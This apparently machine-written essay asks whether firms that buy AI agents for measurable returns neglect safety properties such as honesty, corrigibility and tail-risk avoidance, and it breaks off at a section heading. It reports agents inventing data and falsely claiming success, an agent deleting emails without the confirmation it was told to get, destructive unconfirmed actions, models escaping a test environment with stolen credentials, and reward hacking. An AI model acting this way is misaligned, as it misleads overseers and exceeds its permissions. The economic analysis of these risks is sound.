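# Whether buying AI agents for measurable returns leads firms to neglect safety

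## What firms measure when they adopt AI agents, and which safety properties are hard to measure

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, and has some freedom in how it does so. Firms use agents to process invoices, answer help-desk requests, write software and research products. The deployer is the firm or public body that buys or builds an agent and puts it to work. The developer is the company that trains the model the agent runs on, and is usually a different organisation.

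Deployers increasingly judge agents by return on investment (ROI), which is gain minus cost, divided by cost, calculated over a set period from the firm's own records. Some properties that are very important for safety barely affect those figures. An agent can misreport its work, keep going after someone tells it to stop, or run a small risk of a very large loss, and still show a good return for a year or more. Firms may therefore pay too little for safety and developers may supply too little of it, depending on how firms buy, who pays when things go wrong and how developers respond.

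### How a firm decides on an agent

Firms usually start with a costly process. Freeport-McMoRan, a mining company, looked for high-volume, heavily manual work that relied on the kinds of data agents handle well (Lazzaro, 2026, *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*). It is now introducing agents in about ten areas. The best result so far is in sales invoices, which are complicated because the price depends on the by-products in each load of material. Agents processed roughly $500 million of invoices for one product line, and after six months the company had recorded significant savings and planned to use agents for other lines.

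That is a pilot, a limited trial on real work. Firms use its figures in a business case, which compares the expected gains with the costs to justify paying for expansion. Most business cases include a payback period, the time it takes for savings to cover the initial cost. For example, an agent that costs $600,000 to install and saves $100,000 a month pays back in six months. Deloitte's *AI ROI*, a 2025 survey of 1,854 executives in Europe and the Middle East, found that firms normally expect technology to pay back in seven to 12 months, but usually wait two to four years for a satisfactory return on AI. PYMNTS (2026) asked 60 technology executives at large US companies, and at least half in every industry group expected full payback to take five to six years. So firms will wait years for the full return, but they can decide much sooner whether to extend an agent or drop it, based on results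 from the first months.

Firms most often base the case for buying AI agents on hours saved, tickets closed and cost per task. *Adoption Telemetry*, a 2026 paper on measuring AI use inside firms, reports that the data commercial monitoring platforms now record include running costs, response times, graded output quality, usage and user feedback. Some firms have grown dissatisfied with the simplest counts. Lazzaro found that Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting agents and then stopped, and an Adobe executive wanted to know whether an agent had helped to win a client as well as how much time it saved. Their dissatisfaction is reasonable, since in Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), *The state of AI in 2026*, 80 per cent of respondents said that AI had raised their own productivity, but only 37 per cent credited it with any effect on their company's operating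 earnings.

Deloitte found that firms tend to judge agents on risk management as well as on cost savings and process redesign. But firms often have no figure for a risk, even when they can measure savings from the first month.

### Honesty, corrigibility and tail risk

An honest agent reports truthfully what it did, what it knows and how sure it is. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave agents and hired professionals the same 16 tasks, one of which involved copying data from images of bills into a spreadsheet. One agent could not read the bills, so it invented plausible numbers and did not disclose this. Agents in the study still looked excellent on cost per task. The professionals charged $24.79 on average, while one open-source agent cost $0.94 or $2.39 depending on the model it used, and those averages include the tasks it got wrong. Today's models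 are far more capable, but if nobody checks the work of any model, the firm will count tasks falsely reported as finished among those that were completed.

The problems that lead agents to make false reports are ordinary. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) lists files that an agent cannot open and tools that do not work, and describes an agent that claims to have downloaded a file when it has made the file up. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for failures, and found 16,118 episodes in which a programmer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58 per cent of these episodes the agent had misreported the state of its own work, typically by claiming success too early. The data include only false reports that someone noticed and complained about in the chat, so they omit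 the unnoticed ones, which a buyer would most like to know about.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that much of this behavior comes from "apparent-success-seeking", a general tendency to aim at looking successful, possibly at the expense of other goals. If that is right, a count of closed tickets is a particularly poor measure, because it includes tickets that only look resolved.

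Firms can get better measurements by verifying an agent's work, which means checking that the work is right and that the agent did it in an acceptable way. A help desk that tracks reopened tickets will catch some false closures, and according to *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74 per cent of agents in use depend mainly on human evaluation. Verification takes staff time, and *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) points out that ROI projections based only on speed or accuracy leave out the cost of human oversight. A dishonest agent can therefore look cheaper than it is, because its false reports are counted as completed work and because the business case omits the cost of the people who would catch them.

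Corrigibility means accepting correction, interruption and shutdown without working against them. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, told an agent named OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting on her email. It deleted hundreds of messages without asking, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reported that she trusted the set-up because it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. The model may have disregarded her commands, or the surrounding software may have failed to deliver them. Either failure would have much the same result for a firm, and the weeks of testing had not revealed either one.

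A firm can observe whether an agent accepts correction only when someone corrects it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, interrupt it in 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent, so more than nine in ten turns provide no evidence of how the agent responds to interruption. Most of these interruptions are also mild. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which is a much weaker test than halting an agent in the middle of a task it has strong instructions to finish. Corrigible behaviour can even make an agent score worse, because pausing for approval lowers its measured speed.

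A tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss. An agent that avoids tail risk will, for example, wait for approval from someone with authority before deleting records or publishing a release. Of the 16,118 episodes in Tang and colleagues' data, 11 did damage that was hard to reverse. In one, the agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted work that the programmer had not yet saved to it. In another, it finalised a release without confirmation. Eleven cases in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900, so a pilot of 500 sessions would have about a three-in-four chance of containing none. This rate is rough because the model that graded the episodes matched human experts on severity only 64 per cent of the time. The losses were also confined to single software projects and were far smaller than losses that would threaten a company. Larger losses are presumably rarer still and harder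 to catch in a trial.

Honesty, corrigibility and the avoidance of tail risk all have poor legibility. The political scientist James C. Scott gave the word this use in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which describes how governments made land and people legible through maps, registers and standard measures, and what went wrong when officials then managed by those records alone. In November 2025 Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, applied the term to safety problems, calling a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. Dai used the distinction in an argument about which problems researchers should work on.

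An illegible property is one that decision-makers cannot readily observe or understand from the information they have. A property may be legible to some people in a firm and not others, since an engineer who reads an agent's logs may spot a false report that never reaches the finance director. It can also be illegible to people who know about the problem in general. Executives can learn that agents make false claims, as Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent, Codex, would sometimes claim to have completed tasks that it had not. But they cannot easily find out how often the agent they are about to buy will do this.

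### Two agents and a one-year pilot

A made-up example shows how far the recorded figures can be from the true value. A firm must choose between two agents for the same job. Agent A saves $1.0 million a year after its costs and has a 1 per cent chance each year of a $20 million loss. Agent B, which is more cautious, saves $0.9 million a year and has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of the same loss.

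| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per year, after costs | $1.00m | $0.90m |
| Yearly chance of a $20m loss | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss per year | $0.20m | $0.02m |
| Expected value per year | $0.80m | $0.88m |
| Chance that a one-year pilot shows no loss | 99% | 99.9% |

After expected losses, agent B is worth $80,000 a year more than agent A. But if the firm pilots both for a year, there is about a 99 per cent chance that neither will cause a loss, in which case A comes out $100,000 ahead. If each agent costs $500,000 a year, the firm would then record an ROI of 200 per cent for A and 180 per cent for B. With expected losses included, the ROI would be 160 per cent for A and 176 per cent for B.

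The firm also learns almost nothing about the risk from a year without a loss. A manager might start out thinking that A's yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. After such a year, the manager should lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50 per cent to 49.8 per cent.

To be 95 per cent confident that an agent's yearly risk of a loss is below 1 per cent, the firm needs 299 loss-free agent-years, where an agent-year is one agent at work for one year. If the risk were 1 per cent or more, the probability of no loss in n agent-years would be at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 0.05 when n is ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or about 298.1. By the same reasoning, showing that B's risk is below 0.1 per cent would take almost 3,000 loss-free agent-years.

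Running 300 copies of A for a year would not solve this problem, because the calculation assumes that losses are independent. The copies share a model, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all. Developers also replace their models often, and one model's record is only partial evidence about its successor. Some firms could not do the calculation at all. Executives at Kyndryl and Salesforce told Lazzaro that they did not know how many of their workflows now involved agents. But the calculation applies only to a firm that waits and counts losses. Staged emergencies and records of near misses can produce evidence much faster.

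The example treats a $20 million loss as twenty times as bad as a $1 million loss, which favors A if the larger loss would bankrupt the firm. It also assumes, in B's favor, that B's caution cuts the risk tenfold, and nobody has comparable figures for agents on the market.

### Three separate claims

People who worry that ROI crowds out safety often run three claims together. They need different evidence and call for different remedies.

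One possibility is that firms misjudge their own interest. In this case, the firm would bear the whole $20 million loss but still picks A because A did better in the pilot. It loses an expected $80,000 a year by its own standards, and better information would correct the mistake.

A different claim is that firms judge their own interest correctly but other people bear the loss. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction and so is missing from the price. In the example, A raises the chance of the loss by 0.9 percentage points and saves an extra $100,000, so a fully informed firm does better with A whenever its own share of the loss is under about $11.1 million. If its share is $8 million and customers bear the other $12 million, A is worth $0.92 million a year to the firm and B about $0.89 million. More information will not change that choice,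 though liability might. Real losses can fall on outsiders. Fortune reported that in 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into production systems at Hugging Face, a company outside the test that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

The remaining claim is that developers respond to what buyers reward by investing less in safety. A buyer who knew the risks would pay up to $80,000 a year more for B than for A, while a buyer who goes by the pilot wants B to be $100,000 cheaper. If caution adds anything to production costs, a developer facing the second kind of buyer has little commercial reason to build B. Even if buyers choose badly, developers may have their own reasons to make agents honest and easy to stop, and the training that makes an agent more useful may also make it safer. Developers could also underinvest in safety when every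 buyer chooses sensibly, if the losses fall on others.

Some argue that when buyers pay for measured returns, developers put less effort into whatever buyers do not measure, and safety suffers. Defenders of the market reply that an agent that lies, cannot be stopped or causes disasters costs its deployer money, so buyers have a selfish reason to pay for a safe one. A third group thinks people can fix the measurement problem with tests, certificates and insurance premiums that turn safety into a figure buyers can compare.

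## The case that measured returns crowd out safety

The argument that paying for measured results can damage unmeasured ones is much older than AI agents, and its standard example is teacher pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. In 1989, one teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her pupils the test answers. A school that cares about more than test scores might do better to pay a flat salary.

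When a buyer measures and rewards only some of a supplier's tasks, the supplier can shift effort away from the others. Economists call this the multitask problem. Earlier models of pay mostly dealt with how hard people would work and how much risk they should carry. Holmstrom and Milgrom added that pay also affects how people divide their attention among tasks.

Their example of a building job shows how strong this effect can be. A homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not how much care the contractor takes. Suppose the job is worth nothing without some care, and the contractor can shift time freely between speed and care. Any bonus for finishing early then leads the contractor to spend no time on care. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee, even for a contractor who does not mind risk. This may be why home remodelling contracts seldom reward punctuality, although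 delays are common and disruptive. Commercial building contracts often do reward it, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality.

The fixed fee works only because people do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy the job up to a point and, until they reach that point, will divide their time as the employer asks. If contractors wanted only money, removing the bonus would not make them careful.

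A measure can also mislead when there is only one job to do. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied contracts that pay for something other than what the employer wants, such as commissions based on revenue. Even when the worker is indifferent to risk, these contracts generally fall short of the best possible incentives, by an amount that depends on how the measure relates to the employer's objective. For example, a count of closed help-desk tickets could track customer value closely over a year and still reward false reports on the few days when a tool is broken and an honest agent has to leave tickets open.

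### A developer with two tasks

In the multitask problem as applied to AI, the developer is the supplier and its customers' purchases are the pay. If deployers buy whichever agent shows the best return, they reward the developer only for measured performance, even if no contract penalises safety.

Suppose the developer puts effort t₁ into measured performance and effort t₂ into safety, and chooses the amounts that maximise

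βt₁ + ωt₂ − ½(t₁² + t₂² + 2γt₁t₂)

In the first two terms, the developer gains β in sales from each unit of performance effort and ω in reputation or a clear conscience from each unit of safety effort. The rest is the cost of the effort, which rises faster as the developer does more of either task.

The number γ, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how much the two tasks compete. If γ is positive, they are substitutes, so work on one makes the other harder. Performance and safety might require the same engineers and computing time, or training an agent to wait for approval might slow it down. If γ is negative, they are complements, so work on one makes the other easier. An agent that learns to check its own work might finish more tasks and also report on them more truthfully.

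The developer adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it earns:

β = t₁ + γt₂ and ω = t₂ + γt₁

The first equation gives t₁ = β − γt₂. Putting this into the second gives ω = t₂ + γβ − γ²t₂, and so

t₂ = (ω − γβ) / (1 − γ²)

If this comes out negative, the developer puts no effort into safety at all. The table shows safety effort when ω is 0.5.

| Reward for performance (β) | Tasks compete (γ = 0.5) | Tasks are independent (γ = 0) | Tasks help each other (γ = −0.5) |
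|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

When safety and performance work compete, raising the reward for performance from 0.4 to 1.0 increases performance effort from 0.20 to 1.00 and cuts safety effort to zero. The developer values safety as much as before, but working on it would now lose too many sales. When the two tasks help each other, the same increase in reward raises safety effort by more than 40 per cent.

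The sign of γ therefore matters more than the strength of the pressure. Evidence that firms are obsessed with ROI shows that β is large, but not whether safety effort rises or falls. Only evidence about how models respond to training can settle the sign, which may differ between safety properties. Corrigibility looks like a substitute for performance in at least one respect, because waiting for approval lowers measured speed. Honesty about errors could be either a substitute or a complement.

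The model also holds ω fixed, though a developer with more customers has more reputation to lose. With γ at 0.5, ω would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.8 to keep safety effort at 0.40 as β rises from 0.4 to 1.0. In general, ω must rise by γ for each unit increase in β to keep safety effort constant. If ω rises faster than that, safety effort grows even though the tasks compete. Crowding out therefore occurs only if the tasks compete and the developer's other reasons for safety grow too slowly to offset its stronger commercial incentive.

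### Why buyers do not simply pay less for performance

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer understands that a strong bonus can harm the firm, and so weakens it. If we apply their formula to the developer and leave risk aside, a single buyer should set β at v₁ − γv₂, where v₁ and v₂ are what a unit of performance and a unit of safety are worth to that buyer. If both are worth 1 and γ is 0.5, the buyer should pay 0.5 for performance instead of 1, which raises safety effort from zero to 0.33. If γ is still 0.5 but safety is worth twice as much as performance, the buyer should pay nothing extra for performance.

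This remedy depends on a single employer setting the pay. An AI developer sells to many firms, and its reward depends on their combined choices. A firm that declines the agent with the better figures gives up the measured savings but barely changes how the developer trains its next model. Even if every firm wanted developers to face a weaker reward for performance, each could still choose agents by performance. The multitask problem may therefore be worse in the AI market than in the workplaces it was meant to describe. It would be less severe if a few very large customers, or a government, accounted for much of a developer's sales.

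Paying a flat subscription instead of a fee for each completed task does not fully solve this either. If the firm decides whether to renew by counting completed tasks, the developer has much the same incentive as under a per-task fee.

Buyers can also reward qualities that they can judge but not measure. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found that objective figures and subjective judgement can reinforce each other. More accurate figures make a working relationship more valuable, so the firm has less reason to break a promise that rests only on its own judgement. In some circumstances, the best contract then gives more weight to judgement. Better ROI figures might therefore help a firm reward a developer for candour, but this requires a lasting relationship, which a deployer that switches models every few months lacks.

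Holmstrom and Milgrom describe two further remedies that apply only partly to AI agents. The first is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to someone else. A deployer can similarly have one supplier do the work and another check it, but the training that shapes how an agent performs also shapes how it reports, and hiring a second supplier doesn't make the first one's agent honest. The second remedy is to restrict what a worker may do, which becomes more useful as performance gets harder to measure. This carries over better, since an agent without permission to delete records is much less likely to delete them, whatever its training rewarded.

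Strong rewards can be harmless when whoever earns them also bears the long-run consequences. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed to fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. They explained the difference by ownership, since a franchisee who runs down the restaurant loses its future value and a salaried manager does not. By the same reasoning, sales pressure would do less damage to safety if developers paid for the losses their agents cause.

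### Objectives that leave something out

Developers face the multitask problem too, because they have to turn what they want from a model into something they can train on. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores a system's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to contracts that do not cover every case. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

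Some of these gaps are careless mistakes, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that most are unavoidable. Designers cannot think of every situation, covering more of them costs money, and nobody knows how to write some goals in a form that a system can learn. Contracts between people have the same gaps and still work fairly well, because courts and shared customs supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed building AI that could fill gaps in a similar way. The extent to which current models do this matters, because a model that has absorbed ordinary norms about fraud or politeness may behave acceptably in situations its reward function doesn't cover.

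In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model what happens when an AI system's objective omits some of what a person cares about and nothing fills the gaps. The person values several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. The system is given a proxy, an objective that stands in for what the person wants but includes only some of those attributes. Because resources are limited, the attributes cannot all keep increasing together. The system increases the proxy as far as it can.

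If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Anything above the minimum is a resource that the system could still trade for a little more of what the proxy counts. The person might accept that trade, so this alone does not prove harm. The main theorem gives two conditions under which the person must end up badly off:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Strongly diminishing returns to each attribute are one way to meet this condition.
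- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

If the first condition holds, optimising the proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, however bad, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem applies to every proxy that omits an attribute and increases with each one it includes, whatever optimisation method the system uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated this with a system that recommends content. Its designer values the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four numbers cannot sum to more than 100, so the best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and leaves the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. When they plotted the total over the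 course of such optimisation, it rose at first, levelled off and then fell, whichever two attributes the system maximised. A pilot could easily end while the total was still rising.

The example also shows how much the second condition matters. With a floor of zero, over-optimisation loses 5.9 out of a possible 20, which is bad but limited. Arbitrarily large harm requires an attribute that can become arbitrarily bad. Laws, contract terms and access limits set a floor for many of the things a business agent could damage, but they are less reliable for the rare disasters that make tail risk worrying.

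The other assumptions can fail too. One is that a shared limit on resources forces the attributes to compete, which is close to assuming that γ is positive. Another is that the proxy never changes, but firms do revise their measures, as Kyndryl did when it stopped counting agents.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed revising the proxy as a remedy. If the person regularly updates it to cover whatever currently matters most, each step can bring an improvement, provided the system does not waste resources or change the world faster than the person can react. Another remedy is to make the system leave the omitted attributes as they are, though it is hard to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome. Revision also requires corrigibility, meaning that the system does not interfere when someone changes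 its objective or turns it off. A firm that plans to correct its measures later is therefore relying on a property it probably did not check when it bought the agent.

### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reached a less dramatic conclusion from weaker assumptions. Reward hacking means exploiting gaps in an evaluation to get a high score without doing what the evaluator wanted. Wang and Huang assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the AI system responds to the evaluation, and that its effort is limited.

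A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. The rest comes from goals the system has adopted as its own. A dimension the evaluation misses gets only 1 − λ of its proper weight, while each covered dimension gets extra weight. The missed dimension therefore tends to receive less effort than it would in the best split of the same budget. This split is an equilibrium because the system has no reason to change it while the evaluation stays the same.

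For example, suppose that speed and honesty are equally important and that the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split of effort is half and half. If the evaluation scores only speed, honesty gets 20 per cent of the effort when λ is 0.5 and 39 per cent when λ is 0.2. The theorem holds whenever λ is above zero, but the loss may be small if training has given the system a strong commitment to honesty.

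The theorem compares what a system does with the best it could do, so it does not show that honesty declines over time or that commercial pressure is making models worse. If the effort budget in the example doubles, so does the effort spent on honesty. A newer model could be more honest than the one it replaces and still be less honest than it would have been if somebody had measured honesty.

A second theorem applies specifically to agents. Each tool an agent can use adds something to check, and so do many pairs of tools, since the agent may pass the wrong output from one to the other. If every pair matters, an agent with 5 tools has at least 15 things to check and an agent with 20 tools has at least 210. A firm whose budget covers three checks per tool could check all 15 for the smaller agent, but at most 60 of the 210, or 29 per cent, for the larger one. As the number of tools grows, coverage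 shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows roughly with the square of that number. Wang and Huang derived the testable prediction that the same model should do worse on unevaluated qualities when it has more tools.

This count treats all pairs alike. If a few combinations, such as access to both email and payments, cause most of the harm, a firm can check those and skip most of the rest. A more basic weakness is the fixed budget, which makes the qualities compete by assumption. Wang and Huang accept that effort on one quality may also improve another, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They say this weakens the distortion without removing it, but they don't prove that. Even if they are right that some shortfall remains, safety could still improve as commercial pressure rises, as the two-task model predicts when γ is negative.

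### When doing the work is cheaper than checking it

A firm can understand its own interest and still neglect safety. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) bases its account on two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on experts' wages, their experience and how long mistakes take to show. A compiler reports a coding error in milliseconds, but a bad venture capital investment may take years to show, and someone has to be responsible for the outcome all that time.

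The core model ranks tasks by difficulty i, from 0 to 1. The cost to automate a task is i/K, where K is computing power and usable knowledge. The cost to verify it is wt/S, where w is the wage, t is the delay before the outcome is known, and S is the stock of human experience. A firm prefers an agent if automation costs less than the wage, and it can afford to check the work if verification costs less than a set budget. These two tests sort tasks into four zones.

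| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but it doesn't by itself move them from right to left, because human time and experience limit verification. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the runaway risk zone to grow. They also expect experience to decline, because junior staff will no longer do the routine work they used to learn from.

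Firms have a reason to use agents in the runaway risk zone. Suppose a firm pays a person $60 to assess an insurance claim. An agent does it for $3, and having an expert check the agent's work costs $45. The firm saves $12 per claim with the check and $57 without it. Suppose also that one assessment in 100 contains an error that costs $10,000, and that the check always catches it. The check then prevents an expected loss of $100 for $45. But if the firm bears only 30 per cent of the loss, the check prevents an expected loss of only $30 to the firm, so it is better off skipping the check. The firm would start checking if its share of the loss rose above 45 per cent.

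Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm the "Trojan Horse" externality, because unverified bad work looks like good work until the damage appears. One of their examples is a codebase that passes all its tests but contains a deeply buried vulnerability. They measure the externality as

(1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where L is the amount of work that agents do, s is the share of it that people can verify, and τ is alignment, meaning how closely agents follow human intentions on a scale from 0 to 1. If agents do 1,000 units of work, people can verify 60 per cent and alignment is 0.9, the externality is 40 units. If the work doubles and the verifiable share falls to 50 per cent, it rises to 100 units, although the agents are as well aligned as before.

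In the model, alignment also decays as the gap between what agents can do and what people can verify widens. It settles at T/(T + ηΔ), where T is the share of human time spent steering and checking agents, Δ is the size of the gap, and η is how sensitive alignment is to the gap. With η at 1 and a gap of 0.4, alignment settles at 0.2 if T is 0.1, and at about 0.56 if T is 0.5. Catalini and colleagues chose this equation because it captures an intuition, and did not estimate it from data on real agents. It is the most speculative part of the model, and the argument about unchecked insurance claims does not depend on it.

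Firms also have too little reason to improve verification in general. A firm that works out how to check a kind of task pays the full cost, while others can copy its tools and learn from its precedents. Catalini and colleagues add that buyers who cannot tell checked work from unchecked work will not pay extra for checking, which creates a market for lemons, where bad products drive out good ones.

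Catalini and colleagues conclude that spending on verification falls to the minimum when firms face no liability for failures. In their initial profit function, a firm's revenue depends partly on how much of its output is verified. But they leave revenue out when they solve for verification spending, and consider only the cost of checking and the liability it avoids. With revenue included, a firm facing no liability would still check its work if checking increased its sales. Spending therefore falls to the minimum only if customers pay the same for checked and unchecked work, which is plausible where errors take years to surface but much less so where customers find them within a week.

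The core model also takes wages and the verification budget as given, so it cannot show what happens when expensive failures lead firms to raise the budget. Catalini and colleagues discuss this possibility outside the core model and expect liability and insurance to raise it.

Catalini and colleagues also assume that AI is poor at checking AI. If one model does the work and a similar model checks it, both may miss the same errors, so the firm becomes more confident but not much safer. The paper models this as a large penalty for correlated errors. The real penalty could be much smaller if the checker was trained differently from the worker or has access to different evidence. For some tasks it hardly matters, because checking the work is far easier than doing it. The paper gives mathematical proofs and protein folding as examples where people can confirm an answer without understanding how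 the machine found it.

### The worry within alignment research

Alignment researchers raised a similar concern before firms were buying agents. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano thought that failure would more likely be gradual than a sudden takeover by a malicious AI. Machine learning would increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", which could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe" as society pursued easily measured goals at the expense of more important ones.

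People have always found measurable goals easier to pursue. Christiano worries that machine learning makes the difference much larger, because training needs a score to improve on. Scores could then keep rising long after they had stopped tracking anything people wanted. ROI is one such score, but the argument concerns what developers can train for, so it would apply even if every buyer understood the risks and nobody could push losses onto others. Buyers willing to pay for honesty cannot get much of it if developers have no good way to train for it.

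Companies and governments have long chased misleading numbers without causing a catastrophe. They usually notice eventually, and change the numbers or stop relying on them. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Christiano explained why this kind of correction might stop working. He imagined people delegating their work to something like 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems together would be powerful enough to prevent anyone from reversing the change.

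The reply holds only if two things are true. First, goals that are hard to measure must remain much harder to train for than goals that are easy to measure. Developers already train models on human judgements of quality, which capture things they couldn't write as a formula, though people can misjudge work that merely looks good. Progress on that problem would narrow the gap that Christiano described. Second, delegation must become irreversible before people notice what has gone wrong. A firm that uses one agent to process invoices is far from that point, because it can turn the agent off and do the work by hand as long as it still employs people who know how.

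## The case that buyers have reason to pay for safe agents

The case for the market begins with a firm's power to turn an agent off. If an agent lies about its work or ignores instructions, the firm can stop paying for it, and the developer loses a customer. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect firms, courts and regulators to adapt to it as they did to earlier technologies. They predict that people will keep control of AI mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense".

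### Why an uncontrolled agent might not sell

Organisations usually try a system on minor tasks before they let it make important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a system without common sense will fail early, when failure does little harm. They imagine someone telling a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down at once and redesign it.

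Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says much the same about its customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune (2023) that many early customers were businesses that cared a lot about models not behaving unpredictably or making up facts. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to follow instructions and rarely invent things. If she is right, a developer that neglects honesty and obedience is selling a worse product.

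Starting an agent on minor tasks works for failures the buyer notices. Until somebody checks, an agent that invents data looks better than one that admits it is stuck. But the complaints that Tang and colleagues collected show that users notice a lot, and an annoyed programmer can try a different agent. Starting small helps less against rare failures. Summer Yue, for example, ran trials on a test inbox for weeks without discovering them.

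Narayanan and Kapoor want firms to build in safeguards rather than rely on agents to behave well. Firms would audit agents, monitor them at work, give them only the permissions a task requires, make their actions reversible where possible, and install circuit breakers that halt them when they cross a safety threshold. They concede that having a person approve every action usually fails. It removes much of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving everything without looking or a less safe rival wins the business.

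A firm that can use these controls to block an agent from deleting records has less reason to pay extra for a model that wouldn't delete them anyway. The market could therefore reward safe deployments while giving developers only a weak reason to train honest or corrigible models. This would not trouble Narayanan and Kapoor much, because they think firms can control AI without first solving alignment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

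Critics disagree. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it "deeply wrong" to think that controlling AI requires no technical breakthroughs. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, accepts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that such controls are useful while AI is close to human ability, but expects them to fail against much more capable systems. The OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face is evidence for the critics, since few deployers know as much about containing a model as OpenAI does. But OpenAI was testing those models on hacking, and an agent that processes invoices has much less occasion to attack the systems around it.

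In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI 2027 team, despite their disagreements, all said that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations do not detect. They thought that even in 2029 an agent asked to book a flight to Paris might sometimes fail and then lie that it had succeeded. Undetected misalignment is a good reason to use controls, but it weakens the idea that buyers will reward better-behaved models, because buyers depend on the same evaluations or on cruder ones.

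Researchers also disagree about which buyers matter. The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most careful adopters, such as hospitals buying official prediction tools, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The surveys probably counted different things. Narayanan and Kapoor add that malpractice liability and professional codes discourage doctors from handing their decisions to AI, but many business users of agents face no comparable constraints.

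The AI Futures Project's other example is Grok, the AI built into the social network X. After an untested update in 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept using it to check facts. Most were consumers who paid little or nothing for it, so the episode is weaker evidence of how firms would behave, since they have more to lose from an agent's mistakes.

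### Where people can trace the harm

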